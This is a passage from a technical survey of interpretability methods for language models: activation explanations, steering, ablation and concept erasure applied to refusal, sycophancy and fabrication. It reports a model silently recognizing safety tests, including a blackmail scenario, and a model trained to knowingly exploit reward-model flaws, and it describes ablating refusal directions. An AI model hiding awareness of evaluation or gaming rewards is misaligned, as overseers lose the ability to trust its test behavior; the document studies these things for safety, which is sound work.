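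Because unsupervised search doesn't require a specific question, it can suggest hypotheses for which nobody is likely to have prepared a labeled dataset. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, as if the model were representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to look for and find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

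### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

The most important finding of the Opus 4.6 audit was evidence that the model can recognize a safety test without saying so. Good behavior on a test means less if the model has recognized it. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in the transcript, but an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

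To measure how common this was, the team generated explanations for 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if a grader found a reference to an evaluation in any of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that 16% of transcripts were flagged in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations. In the destructive-coding test, the model never said it suspected an evaluation.

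Because one positive among 50 explanations is enough to flag a transcript, the method is sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of explanations, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a noise floor of about that size, based on two false alarms among 50 internal coding transcripts. Ten of their 16 evaluations exceeded this floor.

Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the team checked whether the measure changed when it should. One check was the comparison between tests and real use. For another, they steered the model with the difference in activations between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched control prompt. Adding this contrastive direction raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measured awareness. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts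 of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks are good evidence that the explanations track something about being tested. They don't show how strongly the model believes it is being tested, or whether that belief changes what it does. On a benchmark, the explanation may reflect only a familiar question format. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote down its suspicion, and the explanations showed no sign of suspicion even at tokens next to where the model had written it.

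### An auditing game

For a test with a known answer, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Its quirks included putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered the common cause of the quirks, which was that the model was knowingly exploiting documented flaws.

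Without access to the training data, auditors with the explanations won only 12 to 15% of the time. Those without the explanations won less than 3% of the time, even when they had a sparse autoencoder, whose features revealed individual quirks but not their cause.

The auditors also benefited from earlier work that had located a relevant feature in a layer just before the middle of the model. The team trained the verbalizer on that layer. Explanations from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific quirks but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

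### False explanations and usable directions

The explanations contain many false statements, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests how much the training objective prevents this. The researchers trained one system on Qwen2.5-7B normally and another with deliberately false initial examples. The second explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the first, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were wrong. Even in the normal system, the share of correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

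A likely reason is that the false examples usually still quoted the last word correctly. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each example, which is about the last word, explained 67% of the variance, so a good reconstruction may be weak evidence that the rest of the explanation is accurate. The larger Opus 4.6 system was more reliable, with 64% of its claims about themes correct but only 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other means.

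One such means is to build a direction from the explanation and test it. The researcher edits the explanation from z to z′, passes both through the reconstructor, and steers with

v = R(z′) − R(z)

In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of a single token, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. In another experiment, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time. The number experiment was also fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

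Generating hundreds of words for every activation is far too slow for routine monitoring, whereas scoring an activation along a direction takes one dot product. Once researchers have formed a hypothesis from an explanation, it makes sense to write contrast pairs for it and compute a difference of means, much as the team did to steer the model's awareness of being tested.

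## Sycophancy and refusal: testing whether the model uses the direction

A direction can separate two sets of examples perfectly without affecting the model's behavior. Refusal and sycophancy are good behaviors for testing whether the model uses a direction because both are easy to score. A model either declines a request or answers it, and when a user objects to a correct answer, it either keeps the answer or gives it up.

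### What detection and steering leave open

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 small open models. Four of these were modified versions without the usual refusal behavior. In those four, the directions' AUROCs were within 0.003 of those for the ordinary chat models. The modified models still represent whether a request is harmful, but this no longer leads them to refuse. A high AUROC therefore shows that a model has the information, but not how the model uses it.

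Steering is stronger evidence that a model uses a direction, though its advantage is smaller than it may seem. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one difference-of-means direction was sufficient and necessary for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 directions for kinds of refusal such as declining harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees. Yet steering along almost any of them made three models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

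The results of ablation varied much more. In Qwen-7B-Chat, single directions removed between 1% and 74% of the refusals of harmful requests, and in Gemma-2-9B they removed at most 14%. A direction representing all 11 kinds of refusal removed 87% in Qwen and 81% in Gemma.

Ablation is better than steering at distinguishing the direction a model relies on from nearby directions, partly because steering has a strength setting and ablation doesn't. Suppose refusal depends on a direction u, and v has a cosine of 0.5 with u. Steering along v moves the activation half as far along u as steering along u itself would, so doubling the strength makes up the difference. If an activation lies along u, ablating v removes only 0.5², or 25%, of its component along u, and the strength can't be increased to remove more.

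### Controls

Either test can still succeed or fail for the wrong reasons. The most basic precaution is to test a direction on prompts that weren't used to compute it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction for capitulation, or abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. In a pilot with 26 examples of giving in and 26 of holding firm, the difference of means reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to compute it, but 0.53 on held-out questions.

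Chance alone can produce such a gap. Suppose the labels are random and the activations vary equally in D independent directions. With n examples in each class, every example pulls its own class average slightly toward itself, so the AUROC on the same examples is about

Φ(√(D/n))

With D = 20 and n = 26, this gives an AUROC of 0.81, the same as in the pilot. For the 143 and 212 examples that Aamir and Bin Adil collected later, the same D gives 0.63, and they measured 0.62. So the fall in AUROC as the sample grew is about what you would expect from noise.

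They held out whole questions because conversations about the same question are nearly duplicates. They also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels to see how high an AUROC it produces when there is nothing to find. As a positive control, they used it to detect whether the user had objected at all, which should be easy, and got an AUROC of 1.000. Without this control, a failure to find a direction might only mean that the code is broken.

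Held-out prompts from the same source can share its flaws. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every harmful request from the main source ended in punctuation, while almost none of the harmless ones did, so final punctuation alone separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Removing the punctuation fixed that problem, and testing on three other collections of prompts guarded against similar ones.

Random directions control for the effect of disturbing the model at all. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that ablating a fitted direction reduced an unwanted kind of answer from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Ablating a random direction gave counts of 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of most answers. One random direction isn't always enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage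 points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

Random directions of equal length may also be too gentle a comparison. For a small push of length c along v, the effect on the model's next-token probabilities is about

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities move, and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive they are to each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of κ. The random control for the persona-subspace ablation had a similar weakness, since it removed much less of a typical activation.

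*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a difference-of-means direction for reducing sycophancy in Qwen3-14B against control directions with similar side effects. It set the strength of each control so that κ on unrelated prompts was about the same, roughly 0.1. Random directions still had 26.5% of the real direction's effect on average, so some of the apparent reduction in sycophancy would come from any disturbance to the model. But none of the 320 random directions reduced sycophancy as much as the real one.

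A third set of controls consisted of 320 directions, each made by reversing a random selection of the contrast pairs before averaging them. Four of these beat the real direction, which was enough to fail the strict test that Luo and colleagues had committed to in advance. All four were very similar to the real direction, with cosines above 0.80. Failure against this control is hard to interpret because reversing pairs can leave much of the original direction in place, whereas a random direction in high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to it.

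Beating random directions shows that the choice of direction matters, but not that the model uses this exact direction. Across all the controls, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) likewise doesn't conclude that its contrastive directions are unique mechanisms, although they had an average effect of 0.124 on its behavioral score, compared with nearly zero for controls matched on length, on side effects or on everything except the labels.

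The behavioral score also needs checking, because an intervention that makes a model disagree with everyone will appear to eliminate sycophancy if the test includes only users who are wrong. Luo and colleagues added a mirror test in which the user was right. In three of four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved answers to mistaken users but worsened answers to correct ones.

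A coherence check catches a simpler failure, where an ablation can look successful because the model is broken and outputs gibberish, which contains no refusals or flattery. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports both kinds of check. Steering greatly reduced sycophantic agreement, while agreement with correct statements of fact stayed above 70%. At least 88% of the answers remained valid, and they didn't get noticeably shorter. The steering direction overlapped almost equally with the subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement, so the geometry at that layer would not have predicted the selective effect.

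Confidence intervals matter because many of these effects are small. If ablation lowers a behavior from 20% to 15% in two independent sets of 100 answers, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −15 to +5 points, which includes zero. Answers to the same question are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow, but resampling whole questions avoids this.

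### Compensation by later layers

Ablating a direction can leave the behavior unchanged even when the model uses that direction, because later layers may write the same information back. Removing the direction at every layer prevents this, but other directions can still partly compensate for its loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many models and described it as imperfect and noisy. The models seemed to have backup components that switch on when others are ablated.

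Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation was there all along. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons with a setting λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it matches the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer. For most components, the contribution followed a straight line,

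E(λ) = a + γλ

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope pushes against the main signal even in the intact model.

Suppose the main neuron adds 10 to the score for the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 3. Ablating the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The model seems to have repaired 3 points of damage, although no other component switched on. By this account, ablation can understate how much a component contributes. The experiments used single neurons and a neutral or reversed signal, so they don't directly show how to correct for this when ablating a behavioral direction. They do suggest varying the amount removed instead of relying on one setting. Setting a component to zero, as ablation usually does, can correspond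 to a different λ for every prompt.

### Two methods in four model families

In April 2026, an independent researcher used the same directions to test detection, steering and ablation of refusal and sycophancy in four model families. The directions came from either difference of means or logistic regression. Nearly every direction detected the behavior on held-out data, with AUROCs of at least 0.91, and steering worked in every case. For ablation, the method that worked depended on the model.

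| Model and behavior | Ablating the difference of means | Ablating the logistic probe | Cosine between plain and corrected means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Works | Works | At least 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behavior rises by 3 points | Works | 0.54 |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Works | No effect | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails | Fails in 3 of 4 saved versions | 0.12 |

The difference of means for Mistral was also the exception in detection, with an AUROC of 0.49.

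The researcher attributes the failures of the difference of means to confounders, such as formality or sentence length, that differ between the two groups of examples. If a confounder varies a lot, it can dominate the difference between the averages. Ablating the resulting direction then mostly removes the confounder and leaves the part that drives the behavior.

A confounder can explain why the behavior survives ablation only if it occurs differently in the test prompts than in the training data. On the training data, ablating the difference of means always closes the gap between the class averages, including any gap along the causal direction. Suppose harmful training requests average 1 point higher than harmless ones on an axis that drives refusal and 5 points higher on formality, so the difference of means is (1, 5). For a new harmful request at (1, 0), with no extra formality, ablation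 removes only 4% of the refusal component. For an informal one at (1, −5), it raises that component from 1 to 1.92. This could explain why ablation sometimes makes refusal more common, as in Gemma-2.

To find such cases, the researcher removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes and recomputed the difference of means. This is a partial version of the correction in the Fisher discriminant, which adjusts for variation in every direction. The procedure kept the plain direction if its cosine similarity with the corrected one was at least 0.80, and otherwise used the corrected one. On Gemma-2, the correction turned the 3-point increase in refusal into a 17-point decrease.

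The full procedure then ablates the chosen direction and computes a confidence interval for the change in behavior. If the interval includes zero, the procedure reports that there is no usable direction. Across 22 test cases, it found a working direction in the 17 that had one and reported none in the other five. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the last step is the ablation test itself, and the cosine only decides which of two directions to ablate.

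The threshold of 0.80 also comes from the same data. No case had a cosine between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that range would have led to the same choices. The researcher is least confident that the threshold will transfer to other behaviors. The evidence so far covers only two behaviors, in one person's experiments.

The logistic probe probably failed for sycophancy in Llama-3 because ablating its direction left most of the difference between the classes in place, as in the two-dimensional example in the first section. Confounding doesn't explain the failure.

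### Erasing everything a linear classifier can read

Ablating a probe's direction doesn't stop a second probe from finding the behavior along another direction. Belrose and colleagues solved this problem in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023). The method uses their theorem from the first section that linear predictors can do no better than guessing if and only if the classes have the same average activation.

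If two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss such as cross-entropy. A linear predictor's average score for a class equals its score at the class average, so both classes have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over each class is at least as large as the loss at that average score, so always guessing that score does at least as well as the predictor. If the class averages differ, some linear predictor can use the difference to do better than a constant guess.

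This is why the difference of means matters so much for erasure. Any linear edit that removes the concept has to eliminate μ₊ − μ₋, whatever direction a probe happens to use. Many edits do this, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least. For a concept with two classes, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − (μ₊ − μ₋) · [w·(h − μ)] / [w·(μ₊ − μ₋)],  with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ is the overall average. The vector w is the Fisher discriminant. LEACE thus measures the concept along the direction that detects it best and subtracts along the difference of means.

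In the two-dimensional example, the difference of means lies along the first axis. Replacing every first coordinate with its average would erase the concept, with an average squared change of 5. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second, which is 1.8 times the second coordinate when both have an average of zero. This also makes the class averages equal, but the average squared change is only 1.76 because the edit keeps the variation that the two coordinates share.

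Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the input of every layer, fitting each edit after making the earlier ones so that later layers couldn't restore the erased information. When they erased parts of speech from LLaMA-7B, its loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same dimension had no measurable effect. A cruder method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, so it would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

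In a separate experiment on the older model BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer did the most damage at layer 11, whereas probes detect that information best in earlier layers. The best layer for detection may therefore be the wrong layer to intervene on.

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers or the model's own nonlinear layers, which may still recover the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still separate the classes by AUROC when their averages are equal, because AUROC depends on ranking. For example, suppose every positive scores 0, while three quarters of the negatives score 1 and the rest score −3. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.25, or 0.75 with the score reversed. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution of examples used to fit the edit. If the labels have a confounder, LEACE erases the confounder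 along with the concept.

### Giving in to user pressure

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) applied many of these controls to eight Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, and the user then objected by expressing doubt, claiming expertise, appealing to emotion or citing other people's opinions. Each objection had five wordings.

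For each question on which a model gave in to some objections and resisted others, the researchers subtracted the average activation before resisting from the average before giving in. They averaged these differences over all such questions to get the capitulation direction. Before collecting data, they decided to call a direction usable only if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold based on shuffled labels. None of the five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer had a usable direction. The three larger models did, with AUROCs of 0.710, 0.720 and 0.778.

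They then ablated the direction at every layer in three models and tested the models on questions not used to compute the direction. A flip is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUROC | Flips without ablation | Change with ablation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
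| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a detectable effect, reducing flips by about 27% in relative terms. The model didn't become more likely to withdraw an answer without giving a new one, so the drop in flips came mostly from keeping its original answers. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had passed the shuffled-label test, so a researcher who relied on statistical significance alone would have reported it as a finding.

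Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction is causal, but three models are weak evidence for that. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a 4.8-point reduction, so its ablation might have worked just as well. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a reduction that large, although the ablation software produced repetitive text in 13% of the Llama conversations, with or without the ablation. Qwen2.5-14B, which had also passed, could have been a fourth case, but the team postponed its ablation to stay within a spending limit.

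Their negative control was a weak direction in a different model. Ablating random directions in Qwen2.5-7B would check more directly whether the 4.8 points came from disturbing the model in general. They also didn't try steering, so they tested whether the direction is necessary for the behavior but not whether it is sufficient.

Small choices in measurement can change the results by as much as the effect being measured. Running the same model at lower numerical precision changed about one label in ten. The language model that graded the answers agreed with a human on 81% of a sample. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of two kinds of objection looked more effective when only flipped answers were counted, and the other did when withdrawn answers were counted too.

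The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each model received each kind of objection only once per question, so a comparison between giving in and resisting always involved two different kinds. Attention heads in the first layer still separated the outcomes better than expected, although they are unlikely to carry information about whether the model will give in. When Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each kind of objection, all the directions within a model had positive cosines with each other. The main direction is therefore unlikely to reflect only the kind of objection, but the kind of objection may still have some influence.

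A weak result in the residual stream might also mean that the signal is elsewhere. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering attention heads reduced sycophancy more effectively than steering the residual stream. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned every attention head in their eight models and found no sign that heads made up for a weak residual direction. The two studies used different prompts and token positions, so the disagreement is unresolved.

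### Two readings of the same harmful request

Even at one layer, a direction depends on which tokens' activations the researcher uses. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of summarizing the activations from the same prompts. One used the activation at the last token, just before the model answers, and the other took the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens.

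The resulting directions for harmfulness were 73 degrees apart on average. Both detected harmfulness well, with average AUROCs of about 0.99 on their own kind of reading, and 0.98 and 0.94 on the other kind.

Removing the last-token direction lowered the AUROC of a newly fitted detector by 0.19 to 0.40 when it read the last token, but changed it by no more than 0.02 when it read the whole prompt. Someone who checked only the last token might conclude that the ablation had removed much of the model's information about harmfulness, even though nearly all of it could still be detected from the whole prompt.

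Llorente-Saguer says that these measurements don't show whether the model has two separate features or one feature that looks different in each reading. The model may represent the harmfulness of the request while processing it, then represent a decision to refuse at the last token. But the largest-value reading combines coordinates from different tokens into a vector that may never occur in the model, so part of the 73-degree angle could come from this way of combining them. Ablating each direction at the tokens where it occurs and measuring refusal would be a better test than comparing angles.

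## Detecting a behavior and changing it: two experiments on the gap

The refusal and sycophancy experiments tested a few ready-made directions and found that some directions that detect a behavior well fail to change it. Two teams then studied this mismatch more directly. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, measured the angle between directions that detect a behavior and a direction meant to change it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous range of directions from a probe to the difference of means and tested each one for both detection and steering. The difference of means steered well in Sadeghi and Becker's study, but in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* it pushed the behavior the wrong way.

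### Questions about things that don't exist

The chat version of Gemma 2-2B usually makes up an answer when asked for the capital of Norlandia, an invented country. Galeone and colleagues wrote 50 questions about invented entities and 50 matched questions about real ones, and recorded the model's activation at the last token of each question. The model fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. The researchers wanted to make it refuse, meaning say that it can't answer.

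From layer 5 of 26 onward, linear probes perfectly separated invented from real entities (AUROC 1.000) on questions they hadn't been trained on. The output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. The signal therefore seems to track how familiar an entity is to the model, and not only whether the name looks made up.

Changing the behavior was much harder than detecting it. The difference of means also had an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less often, by an amount the team doesn't report. Ablating the 500 most discriminative neurons in layer 15 had no effect. Amplifying a dictionary feature from layer 22 by up to 50 times also had no effect, although that feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones.

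The team also built directions without recording any activations. A model's output matrix has one row for each token, and moving the last activation along a row raises that token's score. They averaged the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". This word-based direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 cut fabrication from about 70% to 40% without making the model refuse any real questions. They built a refusal direction the same way, subtracting the average row for words such as "Yes" and "is" from the average for words such as "No" and "cannot".

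The refusal direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the word-based detector (an angle of 83 degrees) and −0.06 with the difference of means. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

The 0.12 probably says more about the word lists than about the model. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is positive in the detector but negative in the refusal direction. The detector uses five words per side and the refusal direction four. If the rows of different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

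(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) · √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11

Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families. They argue that an artifact of token choice wouldn't be so consistent, but they used the same word lists for every model. The overlap could also explain why chat training barely changed Gemma's value (0.1197 before and 0.1200 after). The cosine of −0.06 is better evidence for their main claim, because the difference of means doesn't depend on any word list.

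There is also little evidence that the refusal direction steers better than the detector. In a test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 when steered with the word-based detector, and 16 when steered with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector. Rotating the detector 15 degrees toward the refusal direction gave 18 refusals.

The team then tried the rotated direction on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The intervention is useful, but the team didn't test the unrotated detector on the same questions, so the rotation may have contributed little.

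### The same model, an earlier layer

The dictionary feature's failure doesn't generalize to other features. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already used another dictionary feature to make Gemma 2-2B refuse. They sorted players, films, songs and cities by whether the model could recall facts about them, then looked for features that were active on unknown entities of all four types but not on known ones. The best candidates appeared in the middle layers, and the separation between known and unknown entities leveled off around layer 9.

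They added the chosen feature's decoder column, scaled to about twice the length of the activation itself, at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. The model then refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals, so the feature passed a necessity test too. Steering with a feature for known entities had the opposite effect, and the model invented facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist.

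The results likely differ because of the layer. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity feature weakens the attention of later heads, which normally retrieve facts about the entity and carry them to the end of the prompt. By layer 22 of 26, much of this has probably already happened. Multiplying a feature's activation also does nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive, whereas adding its direction works at any token. But using a middle layer isn't always enough. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the difference of means had no effect there for five groups of factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

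### Output format

For contrast, Galeone and colleagues chose a behavior that is easy to control. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2-2B always wraps its answer in code fences, which are lines of three backticks. The team subtracted the output row for the fence from the row for "{", the character that opens a JSON object. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer, and all the answers were still valid JSON. None of 100 random directions removed any fences. The score along the same direction also separated prompts that led to fences from prompts that led to clean JSON, so a single vector both detected and controlled the behavior.

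This result follows largely from how the team built the direction. Just before the model writes its first token, the score along this direction is close to the difference between the model's scores for "{" and for the fence. The score therefore measures the choice the model is about to make, and raising it changes that choice almost directly. A direction the team built from activations with and without fences was nearly perpendicular to this one.

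### Many perfect detectors

Nearly perpendicular directions can all detect the same thing. The word-based detector and the difference of means both separate invented entities from real ones almost perfectly, though the cosine between them is only 0.11.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two classes differ by 10 standard deviations along a direction w. Let u be a perpendicular direction along which the classes don't differ, with independent variation of the same size. Now consider the directions

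(w + u)/√2 and (w − u)/√2

Along each direction, the classes differ by 10/√2, or 7.1 standard deviations, so the AUROC is Φ(5), which is 0.9999997. Both directions are nearly perfect detectors, and they are perpendicular to each other. If the model refuses when the component along u is high, adding one direction causes refusals and adding the other prevents them, but we can't tell from the detection scores which direction has which effect.

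Many choices of u are possible in a space with 2,304 dimensions, and even more are possible when the dataset is small. Giving each of 100 examples a chosen score puts only 100 conditions on the 2,304 numbers in u. Most directions that meet these conditions have nothing to do with how the model produces its answer.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes a related case in medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes failed on questions that it answered correctly in at least 60% of its attempts. Probes and mean-difference vectors sorted the types of failure about equally well, with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy on a three-way task, but pointed in different directions. None of 29 ways of steering reliably improved the model's answers. The probe's confidence on a question was almost uncorrelated with the effect of steering on it (a correlation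 of −0.002).

In this case, however, the classifier detected failures only weakly. It was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the larger class. Erasing the mean difference with LEACE lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while random erasures had almost no effect. The direction evidently overlaps with something the model needs to answer questions, so steering along it can't correct the failure without other effects.

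### Why the cosine doesn't predict steering

Galeone and colleagues considered using the cosine between a detector and a control direction to predict whether the detector could steer, but rejected the idea. For output format, the cosine is 1 only when the word-based direction is compared with itself. With a detector built from activations, it is close to chance, as it is for invented entities, even though format is easy to steer. There is also no single angle to measure, because many different directions detect equally well.

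The models' behavior supports the same conclusion. The cosine similarity between the word-based directions is low in all three models, even though they respond differently to questions about invented entities. Gemma fabricates most answers, Qwen-2.5-1.5B refuses 40% of the questions, and Llama-3.2-1B refuses them all.

The team suggests that the important question is whether the direction that steers a behavior also detects it. The format direction has an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction detects invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. But this test requires a working steering direction, so researchers can't use it to decide where to look for one. Two behaviors are also too few to show that the test works in general.

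### From a probe to the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker avoid the problem of choosing one detector by testing a whole family:

v(k) ∝ (Σ + kI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and each direction has length one. Along each principal axis of Σ, the formula divides the gap between the means by e + k, where e is the variance within the classes on that axis. When k is small, axes with low variance get large weights. When k is very large, the divisors are nearly equal, so the result is nearly the plain difference of means. If Σ has an inverse, k = 0 gives the Fisher discriminant.

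They express k in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the first section's two-dimensional example, the angle from the difference of means is 61 degrees for the Fisher discriminant and 27 degrees for the direction at k = τ.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. In that case, as k approaches zero, the direction approaches the part of the mean difference along which training examples of the same class don't vary. This part separates the training data perfectly but may be specific to that sample, so the best detector on new data needs some regularization.

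Logistic regression and the difference of means can give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two methods and found average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between their directions for compassion in two models. For honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more, the average cosine was 0.80.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, support the idea that quiet axes cause trouble. They fitted probes that predict a number instead of a class and penalized the squared weights with strength λ. With n examples, the weight along each principal axis is

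c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activations on that axis and the target, and σ² is the variance on that axis. Even an axis unrelated to the target has a small c by chance. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny σ² turns this into a large weight.

One experiment used the birth years of 8,000 people in Llama-2-7B. The researchers intervened by replacing the component of one person's activation along a direction with another person's, then checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved accordingly. The unpenalized probe fitted the birth years best, with a squared error of 0.067 compared with 0.25 for a penalized probe. But intervening along it left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as without intervention. The penalized probe cut this error to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the results of interventions cut it to 6.4.

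Part of the failure is automatic, because people's components hardly differ along a quiet direction, so swapping them barely changes the activation. The team also chose the penalty that worked best for intervention, using the same data on which they reported the result. Still, an unpenalized probe also failed in a toy transformer, where the data included every possible short sequence and so had no sampling noise. A quiet direction can therefore have a real correlation with the target that the model doesn't use.

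### Weights and patterns

A more basic problem with steering along a detector's weights is that some of them may serve only to cancel noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose that one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is large only because it removes the heartbeat. The signal appears only in the first sensor, so its pattern across the two sensors is (1, 0).

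The general relation takes three lines. Let h be an activation with its average subtracted, w the detector's weights, s = w·h the score, and C the covariance of the activations. The pattern a says how activations change when the score changes:

h = as + ε, with ε uncorrelated with s

E[hs] = a E[s²]

a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

The second line multiplies the first by s and takes the average, which removes ε. The third line uses E[hs] = E[hhᵀ]w = Cw. The weights and the pattern point the same way only if multiplying w by C leaves its direction unchanged, for example when all the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

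For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is the difference of means. Write m for μ₊ − μ₋ and p for the share of positives. The total covariance is C = Σ + p(1 − p)mmᵀ, so with w = Σ⁻¹m,

Cw = m + p(1 − p)(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)m

which is a multiple of m. *The Geometry of Truth* already used the two vectors for different purposes. It applied the covariance correction when classifying new statements from the same dataset, and the plain difference of means when intervening.

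The derivation explains why adding w to an activation may produce something unlike any real example of the behavior. It doesn't prove that adding m will work. The pattern describes how activations vary with the label, but later layers may respond to only part of that variation, or none.

### Steering with the same side effect

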